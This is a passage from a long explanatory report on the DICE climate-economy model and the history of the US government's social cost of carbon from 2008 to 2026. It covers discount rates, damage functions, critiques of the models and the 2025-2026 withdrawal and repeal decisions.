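The last step returns to output:

net output = gross output × (1 − share lost to damage) × (1 − share spent on cutting emissions)

In 2020 the share of output spent on cutting emissions is 0.109 × μ^2.6, where μ is the fraction of emissions eliminated. Eliminating half of all emissions would therefore cost 1.8 percent of output, and eliminating all of them 11 percent. People consume part of the net output and invest the rest, which becomes capital for the next step.

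The computer searches for the path of investment and emission cuts that gives people the most welfare over several centuries. With the standard settings, the best path leads to 2.7 °C of warming in 2100, compared with 3.8 °C if current policies continue. The model can also calculate the damage from one extra tonne of carbon dioxide, called the social cost of carbon. All these results assume that every country takes part and charges the same price for carbon, an assumption Barrage and Nordhaus themselves call "optimistic in the extreme".

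### Where the damage function comes from

The figure of 3.1 percent at 3 °C has three parts. Published studies of damage suggest a loss of 1.62 percent, but most of them leave out effects such as extreme weather, social unrest and the loss of species. A separate study of tipping points, where part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly, adds 1 percent. Barrage and Nordhaus add the last 0.5 percent on their own judgement, to allow for whatever the studies missed. About a sixth of the estimate is therefore a guess, though an explicit one that is easy to find and change.

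The shape of the curve is harder to defend. Researchers have almost no evidence about warming above 4 °C, and Barrage and Nordhaus warn readers about using the function there. If damage rose with the cube of temperature instead of the square, the loss at 3 °C could still be 3.1 percent, but the loss at 6 °C would be 25 percent, twice what the quadratic curve gives. The economist Martin Weitzman proposed an even steeper curve, on which 6 °C of warming destroys half of output (Cai 2025, *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*).

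### The discount rate

Most of the damage comes long after the emissions, so the results depend heavily on how much the model discounts the future. Economists usually derive the rate from a formula named after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + ηg

- r is the discount rate.
- ρ (rho) is the pure rate of time preference. It reduces the weight of people's welfare merely because they live later.
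- g is the yearly growth of consumption per person.
- η (eta) sets how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people grow richer. If our grandchildren consume twice as much as we do, an extra dollar is worth 1/2^η as much to them, which is a half if η is 1 and a quarter if η is 2.

In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern completed a review of climate policy for the British government. He thought it wrong to count people's welfare for less because of their date of birth, and set ρ at 0.1 percent, which allows only for the chance that humanity dies out. With η at 1 and growth of about 1.3 percent:

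r = 0.1 + (1 × 1.3) = 1.4 percent

Nordhaus chose inputs that matched the returns investors earn in markets. In his 2008 version ρ was 1.5 percent and η was 2, which with growth of 2 percent gives:

r = 1.5 + (2 × 2) = 5.5 percent

Over a century the gap becomes enormous. The table shows what $1 million of damage a hundred years from now is worth today.

| Discount rate | Value today |
|---|---|
| 1.4 percent (Stern) | $249,000 |
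| 2 percent | $138,000 |
| 3 percent | $52,000 |
| 5 percent | $7,600 |
| 5.5 percent (Nordhaus, 2008) | $4,700 |
| 7 percent | $1,150 |

Stern would spend up to fifty times as much as Nordhaus to prevent the same damage. Stern called for immediate, deep cuts in emissions, while Nordhaus recommended starting slowly. When Nordhaus used Stern's discounting in DICE, the recommended carbon prices were close to those needed to keep warming below 2.5 °C (Nordhaus 2017, *Integrated Assessment Models of Climate Change*). Staying below that limit required a price of $229 a tonne in 2020, compared with the $35 recommended under Nordhaus's own inputs.

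Part of this disagreement is about facts. Statisticians can measure past growth but can only forecast future growth. Economists can estimate how people trade off present and future consumption in their own lives. Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, reports that such data suggest a ρ of 2 to 5 percent and an η of about 1.5 to at least 4.

A person born in 2100 cannot take part in any market today, so a government that relies on market rates is also taking an ethical position. Nordhaus's side has a good practical argument. If ordinary investments earn 5 percent, a climate project that earns 1.4 percent leaves future people poorer than they could have been. But this argument holds only if someone makes the other investment and passes on the proceeds, and no institution exists to do that for a century.

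Ethical arguments can also support a higher discount rate. Someone who cares strongly about inequality will choose a high η, which raises the rate if future people are richer. With an η of 2, Stern's rate would be 2.7 percent.

The profession has moved towards Stern without reaching his figure. In a survey of experts that Cai cites, the median discount rate was 2 percent. The latest DICE uses a ρ of 1 percent and an η of 1.5, which gives an average rate of 3.9 percent for the rest of the century. Barrage and Nordhaus made the change because market interest rates had fallen. They also show what other choices would do:

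| Setting | Social cost of carbon, 2020 | Warming in 2100 on the best path |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $53 | 2.7 °C |
| Discount rate of 5 percent | $33 | 3.0 °C |
| Discount rate of 3 percent | $87 | 2.6 °C |
| Discount rate of 2 percent | $170 | 2.2 °C |
| Discount rate of 1 percent | $429 | 1.9 °C |
| Damage about three times as high | $132 | 1.9 °C |

The last row uses a rival published damage function. Either that function or a 1 percent discount rate is enough to make DICE's results support the international target of 2 °C instead of counting against it. Even the standard version gives only weak grounds for preferring 2.7 °C, because its best path is worth only $24 trillion more than a policy of staying below 2 °C, or 0.4 percent of the present value of all future consumption.

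### The charge that the models are close to useless

Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concluded from this sensitivity that the models are "close to useless as tools for policy analysis". He argued that modellers can choose the inputs freely and so can get almost any result. He called the damage functions "completely made up". Nordhaus had supported his 2008 function with a range from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but the IPCC had taken that range from a survey of similar models.

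Pindyck also doubted DICE's assumption that warming lowers output in a given year but has no direct effect on how fast productivity grows. Studies of more than a hundred countries suggest that heat slows growth. If warming cut yearly growth from 2 to 1.9 percent, for example, output after a century would be 9 percent lower, about three times the loss that DICE gives for 3 °C of warming.

He thought climate science had a similar weakness. The eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide depends on feedbacks, roughly as follows:

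warming = warming without feedbacks ÷ (1 − f)

If warming without feedbacks is 1.2 °C, a feedback strength f of 0.6 gives 3 °C and an f of 0.8 gives 6 °C. A small error in f therefore makes a large difference to the warming estimate, and Pindyck feared that scientists might never determine f precisely. This part of his case is weaker now. In 2013 he cited estimates that implied a 5 percent chance of more than 7 °C, but in 2021 the IPCC put the likely range at 2.5 to 4 °C.

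Pindyck's remaining objection was that the models provide no information about catastrophes, which he considered the best reason for strict climate policy. He wanted governments to tax carbon at once, as a kind of insurance. He proposed asking experts for plausible catastrophes and their probabilities, then calculating how much avoiding them would be worth.

In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2015), Pindyck compared climate-economy models with *The Limits to Growth*, whose computer runs had given weak economics "a veneer of scientific legitimacy". He said he did not mean to equate the two, since climate modellers try to use real science and economics. Even so, Nordhaus now faced much the same complaint he had made about Forrester in 1973.

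Stern, Stiglitz and Taylor (2021) go further in *The Economics of Immense Risk, Urgent Action and Radical Change*, arguing that better damage functions cannot fix the approach. Maximising expected welfare requires listing the possible outcomes and their probabilities. They argue that nobody can do this for climate change, where some plausible outcomes are disastrous. They prefer a "guardrail", which they say most governments already use. A government chooses a limit that avoids the worst risks, checks that the cost is acceptable, and then looks for good ways to stay within it.

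Critics also object to how the models represent the economy. In DICE, the cost of clean technology falls on a fixed schedule, whatever governments do. But a carbon price or a subsidy encourages invention, and Barrage and Nordhaus accept that the evidence for this is "overwhelming". Leaving out this effect makes early action look less valuable than it is. The Sussex group and the World3 team had argued over nearly the same assumption.

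With a temperature guardrail, governments don't need a precise damage estimate, but they still have to choose the limit. Choosing between 1.5 and 2 °C involves judgements about risk, cost and the interests of future people, and most of the cost estimates come from models. The guardrail approach makes the risk of catastrophe more explicit than DICE does, but it is less useful to an official who must decide whether a particular rule for refrigerators is worth its cost.

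### The case for keeping the models

Metcalf and Stock (2015) start with that official in *The Role of Integrated Assessment Models in Climate Policy*. An agency that refuses to put a number on carbon damage treats it as zero in its calculations, and zero is certainly wrong. They suggest thinking of the social cost of carbon as a process that keeps producing better numbers. The process should use the best available science, report a range, be reproducible, undergo regular review by outside experts, and limit politicians' influence as much as possible. It should also show researchers which gaps matter most.

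A panel of experts does poorly on this test, because an expert who simply says "$100 a tonne" gives critics no assumptions to change. Pindyck replied that a model's equations are only the modeller's opinion in another form. He is right about some of the equations, but a critic can still replace the 0.5 percent judgement in DICE and see how the results change.

Weyant (2014), in *Integrated assessment of climate change*, defends the models as a way to learn which assumptions matter and which policies work under many different assumptions. He accepts that the models' results can differ tenfold, but argues that most of the uncertainty comes from gaps in knowledge and would remain without the models.

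Weyant's survey also suggests that agreement among estimates of the social cost of carbon should be treated with caution, because most of them come from three models or their variants. Of 27 studies that produced independent estimates between 1980 and 2012, 19 used some version of DICE or its two main rivals, FUND and PAGE, and most of the other eight simplified or extended one of those three. The US government relied on the same three models for the official values it applies to regulations.

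Pindyck's critique is convincing against presenting 2.7 °C, or a single price, as a scientific finding. It is weaker against using a model to compare assumptions, and he acknowledges that his own alternative still depends on a discount rate.

### How the projections changed

The 1992 code still runs on modern software, so Nordhaus could check his own record. Nordhaus (2018), in *Evolution of modeling of the economics of global warming*, compares the old projections for 2015 with actual figures:

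| 2015 | Projected in 1992 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| World output | $77.6 trillion | $105 trillion |
| Industrial emissions of carbon dioxide | 42.3 billion tonnes | 35.7 billion tonnes |
| Carbon dioxide in the air, parts per million | 399 | 400 |
| Warming | 1.16 °C | 0.85 °C |

The projected concentration was almost exact even though projected emissions for the year were too high, so errors probably cancelled out. How accurate the temperature projection appears depends on the starting point used to measure warming. Barrage and Nordhaus measure from 1765 and put actual warming at 1.15 °C, which nearly matches the projection.

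The economic projections changed most. Nordhaus raised projected output in 2100 from $219 trillion in the 1992 version of his model to $816 trillion in the 2016 version. Part of the increase came from a different way of converting currencies, and much of the rest from faster expected productivity growth. Barrage and Nordhaus call the history of these projections "a complete disaster" and blame the gloomy 1980s view of growth, citing *The Limits to Growth* as an example. Nordhaus had attacked such pessimism in 1973, but some of it still got into his model.

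The estimated social cost of carbon for 2015 rose from $4.54 to $30.98 per tonne. Nordhaus changed one part of the old model at a time to find out why. The new carbon cycle raised the estimate by 66 percent, the damage function by 59 percent, the discounting inputs by 47 percent and the higher starting output by 36 percent. These effects multiply:

1.66 × 1.59 × 1.47 × 1.36 ≈ 5.3

Smaller changes bring the total to about 6.8. A government that had adopted the early figure would have undervalued carbon damage for many separate reasons. Nordhaus expects more large revisions.

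### Errors in the climate equations

He had found the environmental side of DICE fairly stable, but it could still be wrong. Folini, Kübler and colleagues (2022), in *The climate in climate economics*, tested the 2016 version against the large models that climate scientists use. In one test they added 100 billion tonnes of carbon to the air at once and tracked how much remained. In another they suddenly quadrupled the carbon dioxide concentration and tracked the warming.

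The DICE model's simulated climate kept too much carbon dioxide in the air and warmed too slowly. These errors partly offset each other only when the model assumed no climate policy, which made those temperature projections look plausible. Under strong policy, DICE projected higher temperatures on its optimal path than even a high-warming climate model would.

The faults also made the discount rate look more important than it is. If a model's warming comes too late, too much of the damage falls in the distant future, where the rate matters most. Using a rate of 2 percent instead of 5 percent makes damage thirty years away worth 2.4 times as much, and damage a hundred years away worth 18 times as much. When Folini and colleagues corrected the equations and kept the standard economic inputs, the social cost of carbon hardly changed, but it responded much less to the discount rate. Part of a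 disagreement that looked purely ethical therefore came from a mistake that climate scientists could have found.

It had gone unnoticed partly because economists and climate scientists seldom tested their models against each other. Earlier critics had wanted to replace the climate equations altogether, but Folini and colleagues showed that new parameters were enough. Barrage and Nordhaus replaced the carbon cycle anyway in their 2023 version. Uncertainty about the climate itself remains, and the social cost of carbon can differ by a factor of four depending on which large climate model one follows.

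### Risk and damage in recent work

In much recent work, researchers try to add the catastrophes that Pindyck said the models ignored. In the versions that Cai reviews, tipping points such as the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet occur at random, with a probability that rises with temperature. With five interacting tipping points, the initial social cost of carbon is nearly eight times as high. In simpler versions with one tipping point, the social cost of carbon drops as soon as the event happens, because cutting emissions can no longer prevent it. These models show that economists can represent catastrophes, despite claims that they cannot, but someone still has to supply the probabilities and the damage.

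Other researchers have tried to replace guesswork about damage with statistics. In 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research reported in *Nature* that the world economy was already committed to a 19 percent loss of income within 26 years. A network of central banks built the result into its scenarios for testing banks. In 2025 other economists showed that removing faulty data from one country, Uzbekistan, cut the projected loss by 2100 under high emissions from 62 to 23 percent. The three researchers corrected the data and got a somewhat smaller loss for mid-century with much wider uncertainty, and the paper was withdrawn in December 2025. The critics could find the fault because the data and code were public, but by then the network had been using the result for about a year.

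### The larger models behind the IPCC's scenarios

DICE has a few dozen equations. The models behind the IPCC's scenarios are far larger and represent power stations, vehicles, farms and forests, usually region by region. According to Nordhaus, some integrated assessment models have as many as half a million variables. Most of the scenario models calculate the cheapest way to stay within a limit on emissions or temperature that the modeller sets, rather than how much warming is best.

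Climate scientists then feed the resulting emissions into their own models to project temperature, rainfall and sea level. Modelers rarely feed these projections back into the economic models, so a drought projected for 2060 usually has no effect on the scenario's economy.

Larger models are harder to check. Nordhaus described a proprietary American model with about 40,000 lines of code, which was so complicated that its developers had never transferred it to another group. Several of the main teams behind the IPCC's scenarios have since published their code, though an outsider may need months to learn how to run it.

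The IPCC does not run these models. It commissioned the set of scenarios it published in 2000, but in 2006 it decided to leave the next set to researchers. The researchers selected four from the existing literature and called them Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs). Modelling teams in the Netherlands, the United States, Japan and Austria each produced one. Governments approve the summaries of IPCC reports line by line, but they did not choose the scenarios' assumptions about coal or population.

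### Removing carbon dioxide later

In 2014 the IPCC reviewed several hundred scenarios that gave the world at least an even chance of staying below 2 °C. The climate scientist Kevin Anderson found that 344 of 400 relied on removing carbon dioxide from the air on a large scale. Most of those did so by growing plants, burning them for energy, and capturing and burying the carbon dioxide, a method that barely existed.

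The discount rate helps to explain why. Suppose a company can avoid a tonne of emissions today for $50, or remove a tonne in fifty years for $200. At a discount rate of 5 percent, which is common in these models, the later removal costs $17 in today's money, so the model selects it. At 2 percent it costs $74, so the model selects the cut today. Johannes Emmerling and colleagues tested this in 2019 and found that lowering the rate from 5 to 2 percent would reduce net removal over the century by about 300 billion tonnes. A model with no damage function can therefore still contain an ethical judgement about the future in its discount rate, where few readers would look for it.

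In 2016 Anderson and Glen Peters called the reliance on carbon removal an unjust gamble. If the technology fails, younger people live with the extra warming, while the people who postponed emissions cuts have already benefited. Modellers answered that they were only showing what it would take to meet a target governments had chosen. Some emissions, such as those from aircraft and cattle, are also very hard to eliminate, so reaching net zero will require some removal.

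Both sides are partly right, but the scenarios made a difficult target look closer than it was. Researchers estimated in 2024 that the world removes about 2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, nearly all of it by planting and managing forests. Newer methods, including the one the scenarios relied on, removed about 1.3 million tonnes.

Whether 2 °C is possible without such removal depends on the model, and "infeasible" in a report of this kind often means infeasible under one team's assumptions. In 2017 Nordhaus wrote that DICE could not meet the target without technology for net removal by mid-century. The 2023 version allows no net removal before 2120 and still meets the target, partly because governments in the model can also cut other greenhouse gases.

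### RCP8.5 as a forecast

The highest of the four pathways is RCP8.5, named after the 8.5 watts of extra heating per square metre that it reaches in 2100. The Austrian team assumed a population of about 12 billion, slow technical progress, no climate policy and several times as much coal as the world burns now. Warming exceeds 4 °C by 2100. The researchers who selected the pathways wanted one near the top of the published range, and the team described RCP8.5 in its paper as "a scenario of comparatively high greenhouse gas emissions".

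Climate scientists had a good reason to use the high-emissions scenario, because a strong signal is easier to distinguish from natural variation in the weather. But many studies of floods, crops and disease later called it "business as usual", and newspapers reported their results as forecasts of what would happen if governments did nothing more.

In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that cheaper clean energy had made RCP8.5 increasingly unlikely and that researchers should stop presenting it as the expected outcome. Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues replied that total emissions since 2005 had been within 1 percent of the pathway. That was accurate, but it was a poor test because the four pathways had barely separated by then. Early comparisons with World3 had the same weakness. Schwalm's group argued more convincingly that if thawing soils and dying forests release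 more carbon than expected, concentrations could still be high even with lower human emissions. In 2021 the IPCC described the likelihood of emissions as high as those in RCP8.5 as low but did not rule out reaching its concentrations.

Hausfather and Peters wanted RCP8.5 to be labelled more carefully. In May 2025 President Trump used the same weakness for another purpose, citing federal agencies' use of the scenario as an example of misleading science in an executive order on scientific standards. Current policies still lead to almost 3 °C of warming by most recent estimates, so replacing the extreme scenario does not remove the case for cutting emissions.

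DICE has a similar problem. Its baseline assumes that current policies continue indefinitely, and yearly emissions reach 90 billion tonnes in 2100, about twice today's level and not far below the 105 billion or so in RCP8.5. If RCP8.5 is implausible, DICE's baseline estimate of the social cost of carbon, $61 a tonne, is also questionable.

An international committee of climate scientists and modellers has designed a new set of scenarios for the IPCC's next assessment, after inviting comments on a draft. Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues describe seven scenarios, ranging from very low to high emissions. They judge the emissions in the successor to RCP8.5 implausible because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent trends, and their new high scenario has lower emissions. They also had to replace the old low scenarios, which assumed that emissions would start falling steeply around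 2020, because that did not happen. One of the new scenarios still depends on removing very large amounts of carbon dioxide later in the century, but its name, "low to negative", now indicates this.

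## How the US government put a price on carbon damage, 2008 to 2026

In 2006 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) set new American fuel-economy standards for pickups, vans and sport utility vehicles. It set them at the level where one more improvement in fuel-saving technology would cost as much as it was worth. NHTSA counted the fuel that drivers would save but put no value on the reduction in carbon dioxide emissions, which biased the calculation toward a weaker standard.

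Environmental groups and several states sued. NHTSA answered that published estimates of the benefit varied too widely to use. Commenters had given it figures from $8 to $26.50 per tonne of carbon dioxide. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, had used the equivalent of $13.60, or about 12 cents per gallon of gasoline. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, called the omission arbitrary. The judges accepted that there was a range of values but held that the right one was "certainly not zero". NHTSA's lawyers insisted that assigning no value was different from assigning a value of zero, but the judges saw no difference.

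The court's reasoning applied only to agencies that set standards by comparing costs and benefits but leave out a large benefit. Those agencies now needed a figure for carbon damage. The court didn't specify one, and at first each agency chose its own.

| Who decided | Dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide | Damage abroad counted? |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Transportation, proposed rule, 2008 | $7, tested from $0 to $14 | No |
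| Department of Energy, October 2008 | $0 to $20 | No |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), preliminary, 2008 | $40 at a discount rate of about 3 percent, $68 at about 2 percent | Yes |
| Department of Transportation, final rule for 2011 models | $2 for damage in the United States, $33 for the world | Shown both ways |
| Interagency group, interim, 2009 | $19, within a range of $5 to $55 | Yes |
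| Interagency group, 2010 | $21 at 3 percent, $5 at 5 percent, $35 at 2.5 percent | Yes |

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever department prevents it, so these differences were hard to defend. In 2009 the Council of Economic Advisers and the White House budget office brought six agencies and several White House offices together to agree on one set of values. The group reached a rough interim figure by averaging published results, which gave $5 at one discount rate and $33 at another, and taking the midpoint.

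### Three models and one average

The final values appeared in February 2010 in the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2010). The group used the DICE model and its two main rivals, PAGE and FUND. It left most of each model alone but gave all three the same inputs:

- a probability distribution for the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide eventually causes
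- five scenarios for population, output and emissions
- three discount rates: 2.5, 3 and 5 percent.

Each model calculated future damage with and without some extra emissions. The difference, discounted to the year of emission, gave the damage per tonne. At each discount rate, the group averaged the results from all fifteen combinations of three models and five scenarios. For a tonne emitted in 2010, the averages were $5, $21 and $35 in 2007 dollars. The group added a fourth value of $65, the 95th percentile of the results at the 3 percent discount rate, to represent worse damage than expected.

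It asked agencies to consider all four values but named $21 as the central one. Suppose a rule for refrigerators costs $30 million, avoids a million tonnes of emissions and has no other effects. The rule has a net cost of $9 million at $21 a tonne and a net benefit of $5 million at $35. The values also rose with the year of emission, because a tonne emitted later would do more damage in a warmer climate and a larger economy. The central value for 2050 was $45.

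### What science could settle

The group's choice closest to pure science was how much warming to assume from a doubling of carbon dioxide. It consulted several of the relevant IPCC chapter's lead authors and fitted four candidate probability distributions to the panel's findings, all with a median of 3 °C. It chose the one that scientists had derived from the physics of feedbacks, which also gave extreme warming a higher probability than the other three did.

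The group took its five scenarios from a Stanford comparison of ten models. Yearly emissions in 2100 ranged from 13 billion to 118 billion tonnes across the five. The group considered assigning probabilities to the scenarios but found too little information to do so rigorously. Averaging them equally assigns probabilities implicitly, because each scenario gets a weight of 20 percent.

The group also gave the models equal weight, though their damage estimates differed sharply. At low levels of warming, FUND's estimate was below the 5th percentile of PAGE's range, while DICE's was around the 95th. FUND includes gains from warming, such as better harvests and fewer deaths from cold. The group could not find better damage functions without starting its own research programme. Equal weighting also lets a committee avoid deciding which model is wrong.

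The discount rate involved the most judgement. The group preferred to base rates on how people actually save and invest rather than on ethical argument. Government bonds had returned about 2.7 percent a year after inflation and tax, which supported a rate of 3 percent. Shares had returned about 5 percent after tax, which would be the better guide if climate damage is worst when the economy does well. The lowest rate allowed for uncertainty about future interest rates, which lowers the effective rate over long periods. If the right rate is equally likely to be 1 or 5 percent, $1,000 of damage in a century is worth either $370 or $8 today. The average of those two values is $189, which corresponds to a rate of 1.7 percent, although the average of the two rates is 3 percent.

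These are economic arguments, but the group acknowledged the "deeply normative dimensions" of the debate. In its standing guidance, the White House told agencies to use discount rates of both 3 and 7 percent, and suggested also testing a lower rate when a policy would affect later generations. The group dropped 7 percent because it reasoned that climate damage reduces consumption, and the guidance recommended 3 percent for effects on consumption. It also found rates near Stern's 1.4 percent hard to justify.

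Counting damage abroad was a policy choice too. The standing guidance required an analysis of effects on Americans and made foreign effects optional. The group chose a global value because American emissions cause damage worldwide and because the United States needs other countries to cut theirs. It estimated that Americans would suffer 7 to 23 percent of the damage. Counting only that share would have reduced the central value from $21 to between $1.50 and $5. Giving extra weight to losses in poor countries would have raised the value, but the group decided against it.

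The group never published an account of which agency wanted which rate, so outsiders can see where the members had to agree but not how they reached agreement. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the group had made its decisions by consensus.

### New values under four administrations

The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2013) raised the values substantially. The group kept its scenarios and discount rates and switched to newer versions of the three models. The new values first appeared in an energy rule for microwave ovens. Critics in Congress and industry complained that the government had changed a number affecting many regulations without first asking for comments, and the White House then invited them. By August 2016 the group had added values for methane and nitrous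 oxide and changed its name to the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases (*Technical Support Document*, 2016).

That month, the federal appeals court in Chicago upheld the Department of Energy's use of the number in an efficiency rule. Refrigerator manufacturers had challenged the rule partly because the department counted damage outside the United States and over several centuries.

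In March 2017 President Trump issued an executive order that disbanded the group, withdrew its documents and told agencies to return to the older guidance. EPA and other agencies then counted only damage inside the United States and used discount rates of 3 and 7 percent. Either change alone would have greatly lowered the estimate. The 2010 document's central value for 2020 was $26, and counting only a domestic share of 7 to 23 percent reduces it to between $2 and $6. At a 7 percent discount rate, damage a century away is worth about a forty-fifth of what it is worth at 3 percent. In 2020 a federal court in California ruled that the Interior Department had acted arbitrarily when it used a domestic value for methane to justify repealing limits on gas leaks.

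President Biden re-established the group on his first day in office in January 2021. A month later it brought back the 2016 estimates as interim values, adjusted for inflation. These counted global damage and used the original discount rates. A group of Republican-led states persuaded a judge in Louisiana to block the values in February 2022, but an appeals court suspended the order within weeks. It dismissed the case that autumn because the states had not shown that the estimates themselves, rather than some later rule, harmed them.

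The group was supposed to replace the interim values by early 2022 but never did. EPA published its own values in late 2023 with a rule on methane from oil and gas production. Its central value was $190, compared with $26 for the same year of emission in the 2010 document, and inflation explains only a small part of the increase. EPA had replaced all the damage functions and lowered the central discount rate from 3 to 2 percent, which by itself nearly doubles the result in DICE.

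### The National Academies' repairs

EPA was following advice that the Obama administration had requested. In January 2017 a committee of the National Academies proposed taking the calculation apart. An analyst using the 2010 method could not easily improve one component, because each of the three models had its own climate equations and its own damage function. The committee recommended four separate modules:

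- one projects population, output and emissions
- one turns emissions into warming
- one turns warming into damage
- one discounts the damage.

Specialists could then test and replace each module without rebuilding the others. For example, a climate scientist could have found the faults in DICE's carbon cycle by comparing the second module with larger climate models. The committee also wanted the government to update the estimate about every five years, with public comment and outside review. It asked the government to state the uncertainty at each step and carry it through to the final result. It wanted the discount rate tied to economic growth by the Ramsey formula, so that the rate would be lower in a future where people stay poor.

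EPA adopted nearly all of the committee's recommendations in 2023. It used separate modules, including three different estimates of damage, linked the discount rate to economic growth, invited comments and sent the draft to independent reviewers. The new values were easier to check than those of 2010 and rested on much newer research. But updates never became routine. The first Trump administration had abolished the group two months after the committee reported, and the second withdrew the 2023 values just over a year after EPA published them.

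The repairs addressed the quality of the estimate, but a president could revoke it however it was calculated, because the group existed only by executive decision. Congress created the Congressional Budget Office by statute and wrote many of its estimating rules into law, but never required agencies to use a common carbon value.

### Was the value tuned to justify regulation?

Opponents of the number saw its history as evidence of manipulation. They argued that an administration that wanted climate rules had convened the group, staffed it with its own officials and obtained a value that made those rules look better. The group had departed from the standing guidance by counting damage abroad and dropping the 7 percent rate, both of which raised the value. Analysts at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, reran the models with a 7 percent rate and got far lower values, including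 some negative ones from FUND. Pindyck's criticism that modellers can get almost any result they want gave the opponents' argument academic support.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025), some members of Congress question whether the method used for the estimates is consistent with federal guidance, and others think the estimates are outdated and too low.

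The 2010 document is weak evidence of tuning. If the group had simply wanted a high number, it would have accepted Stern's discount rate or given more weight to losses in poor countries, but it rejected both and gave its reasons. It also published its inputs, which let Heritage rerun the models. The later history supports the critics better. Since 2009 the government has used a global value under Democratic presidents and a domestic value or none under a Republican. No discovery about the climate explains those reversals. Critics of the 2017 values could likewise allege downward tuning, since both changes made that year lowered the number.

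Defenders answer that leaving carbon out is the same as entering zero, as the Ninth Circuit held in 2008 and Metcalf and Stock argued in 2015. This argument shows that some positive number is better than none, but it gives no reason to prefer $190 to $21, which is the choice that matters for many rules.

### The withdrawal of 2025

On 20 January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that again disbanded the group and criticised the estimate for "logical deficiencies, a poor basis in empirical science, politicization" and the lack of a foundation in legislation. In May, Jeffrey Clark, then acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025) that the government would no longer maintain a common value. The trade publication E&E News identified the metric Clark had revoked as the $190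 value in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* (Chemnick, 2025).

Clark's memorandum tells agencies to consider greenhouse gases only where a statute plainly requires it, and then to do the minimum. Agencies that must count tonnes of emissions are told not to convert them into dollars. Clark expected "few to none" cases in which an agency would still have to make that conversion, and the memorandum tells agencies in those cases to follow the older guidance on discount rates and damage abroad.

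He justified this with a list of uncertainties, including future economic growth, population, technology and the choice of discount rate. These are real, and the 2010 document discussed most of them at length. He also listed whether human emissions are changing the climate at all, but the scientific evidence on that question is far stronger than the evidence on damage in dollars. He argued that monetary estimates would mislead the public, because officials would weigh highly uncertain dollar figures against more concrete costs.

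NHTSA had made nearly the same argument in 2006, and the Ninth Circuit had rejected it. Clark anticipated this objection and said he knew of no Supreme Court decision requiring agencies to quantify or price emissions. He added that if an appeals court found such a requirement in a statute, the agency should ask the Justice Department about "nonacquiescence", which means obeying a court's ruling in the case at hand but not following it in others.

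Robert Kopp, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, said the policy in effect treated the cost of carbon as zero and "arbitrarily and capriciously" ignored the science and economics. "Arbitrary and capricious" is also the legal standard under which judges overturn agency decisions. Michael Greenstone, a University of Chicago economist who helped convene the original group, said that "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy. Both comments appear in The New York Times' *carbon ostrich of climate change* (2025).

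### Repeals without a carbon price

In February 2026 EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, and with it all greenhouse gas standards for road vehicles. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) compares EPA's calculations for the repeal with those for the standards it adopted in 2024:

| EPA decision | Change in emissions, 2027 to 2055 | Net benefit |
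|---|---|---|
| Standards for cars and lighter trucks, 2024 | 7.2 billion tonnes less | $2 trillion |
| Standards for heavy trucks, 2024 | 1.0 billion tonnes less | $280 billion |
| Repeal, 2026 | 8.3 billion tonnes more | Between −$180 billion and $920 billion |

EPA's two estimates of the change in emissions almost cancel out, so the agency's view of the tonnage changed little, but it stopped putting a price on those emissions. By a rough calculation, 8.3 billion tonnes would cost about $170 billion at $21 a tonne, and the repeal would still have a large net benefit in EPA's most favourable scenario. At $190 a tonne, they would cost about $1.6 trillion, and the repeal would have a net cost in every scenario. In the most favourable scenario, the net benefit disappears at about $111 a tonne. This calculation ignores the rise in the value of a tonne over time and the discounting of later emissions,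 which partly offset each other.

Other changes to the analysis also favored the repeal. EPA left out the health effects of the extra soot and smog, and in some scenarios it counted only two and a half years of fuel costs. It also updated its assumptions to reflect that Congress had ended tax credits for electric cars. Because of these changes, the Congressional Research Service warns that the 2024 and 2026 estimates are difficult to compare.

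EPA reasoned that the repeal would change global temperature so little that the uncertainty in the estimates would exceed the effect. The economists Joshua Linn and Kristen McCormack reject this reasoning in *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published by Resources for the Future in August 2026. They argue that many small changes add up, and that an analyst can include an uncertain cost along with its uncertainty. EPA's objection would also apply to almost any other climate rule, since no single rule changes the temperature much. Including carbon damage and modelling the effect on car buyers directly, they estimated that repealing the standards for cars and light trucks would cost at least $700 billion through 2050. Resources for the Future is not neutral, because its researchers helped develop the methods behind the $190 value. But the estimate also depends on lifetime fuel costs, so a lower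 carbon price alone would not eliminate it.

Outsiders had less chance to check the repeal than the original finding. EPA issued no technical support document with the repeal. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, 24 state attorneys general and environmental and health groups asked EPA in April to reconsider because the final rule relied on analysis EPA did after the public comment period closed.

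Opponents of the repeal have also sued in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), on the blog Watts Up With That?, which opposes most climate regulation, complained that by mid-August, six months after the case began, the court had not set a timetable for the main arguments. The judges may never consider the missing carbon price. EPA mainly argues that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority to regulate vehicles because of climate change, and if the judges agree, they could uphold the repeal whatever the damage per tonne. The 2008 decision also came from a different appeals court, so the Washington judges need not follow it.

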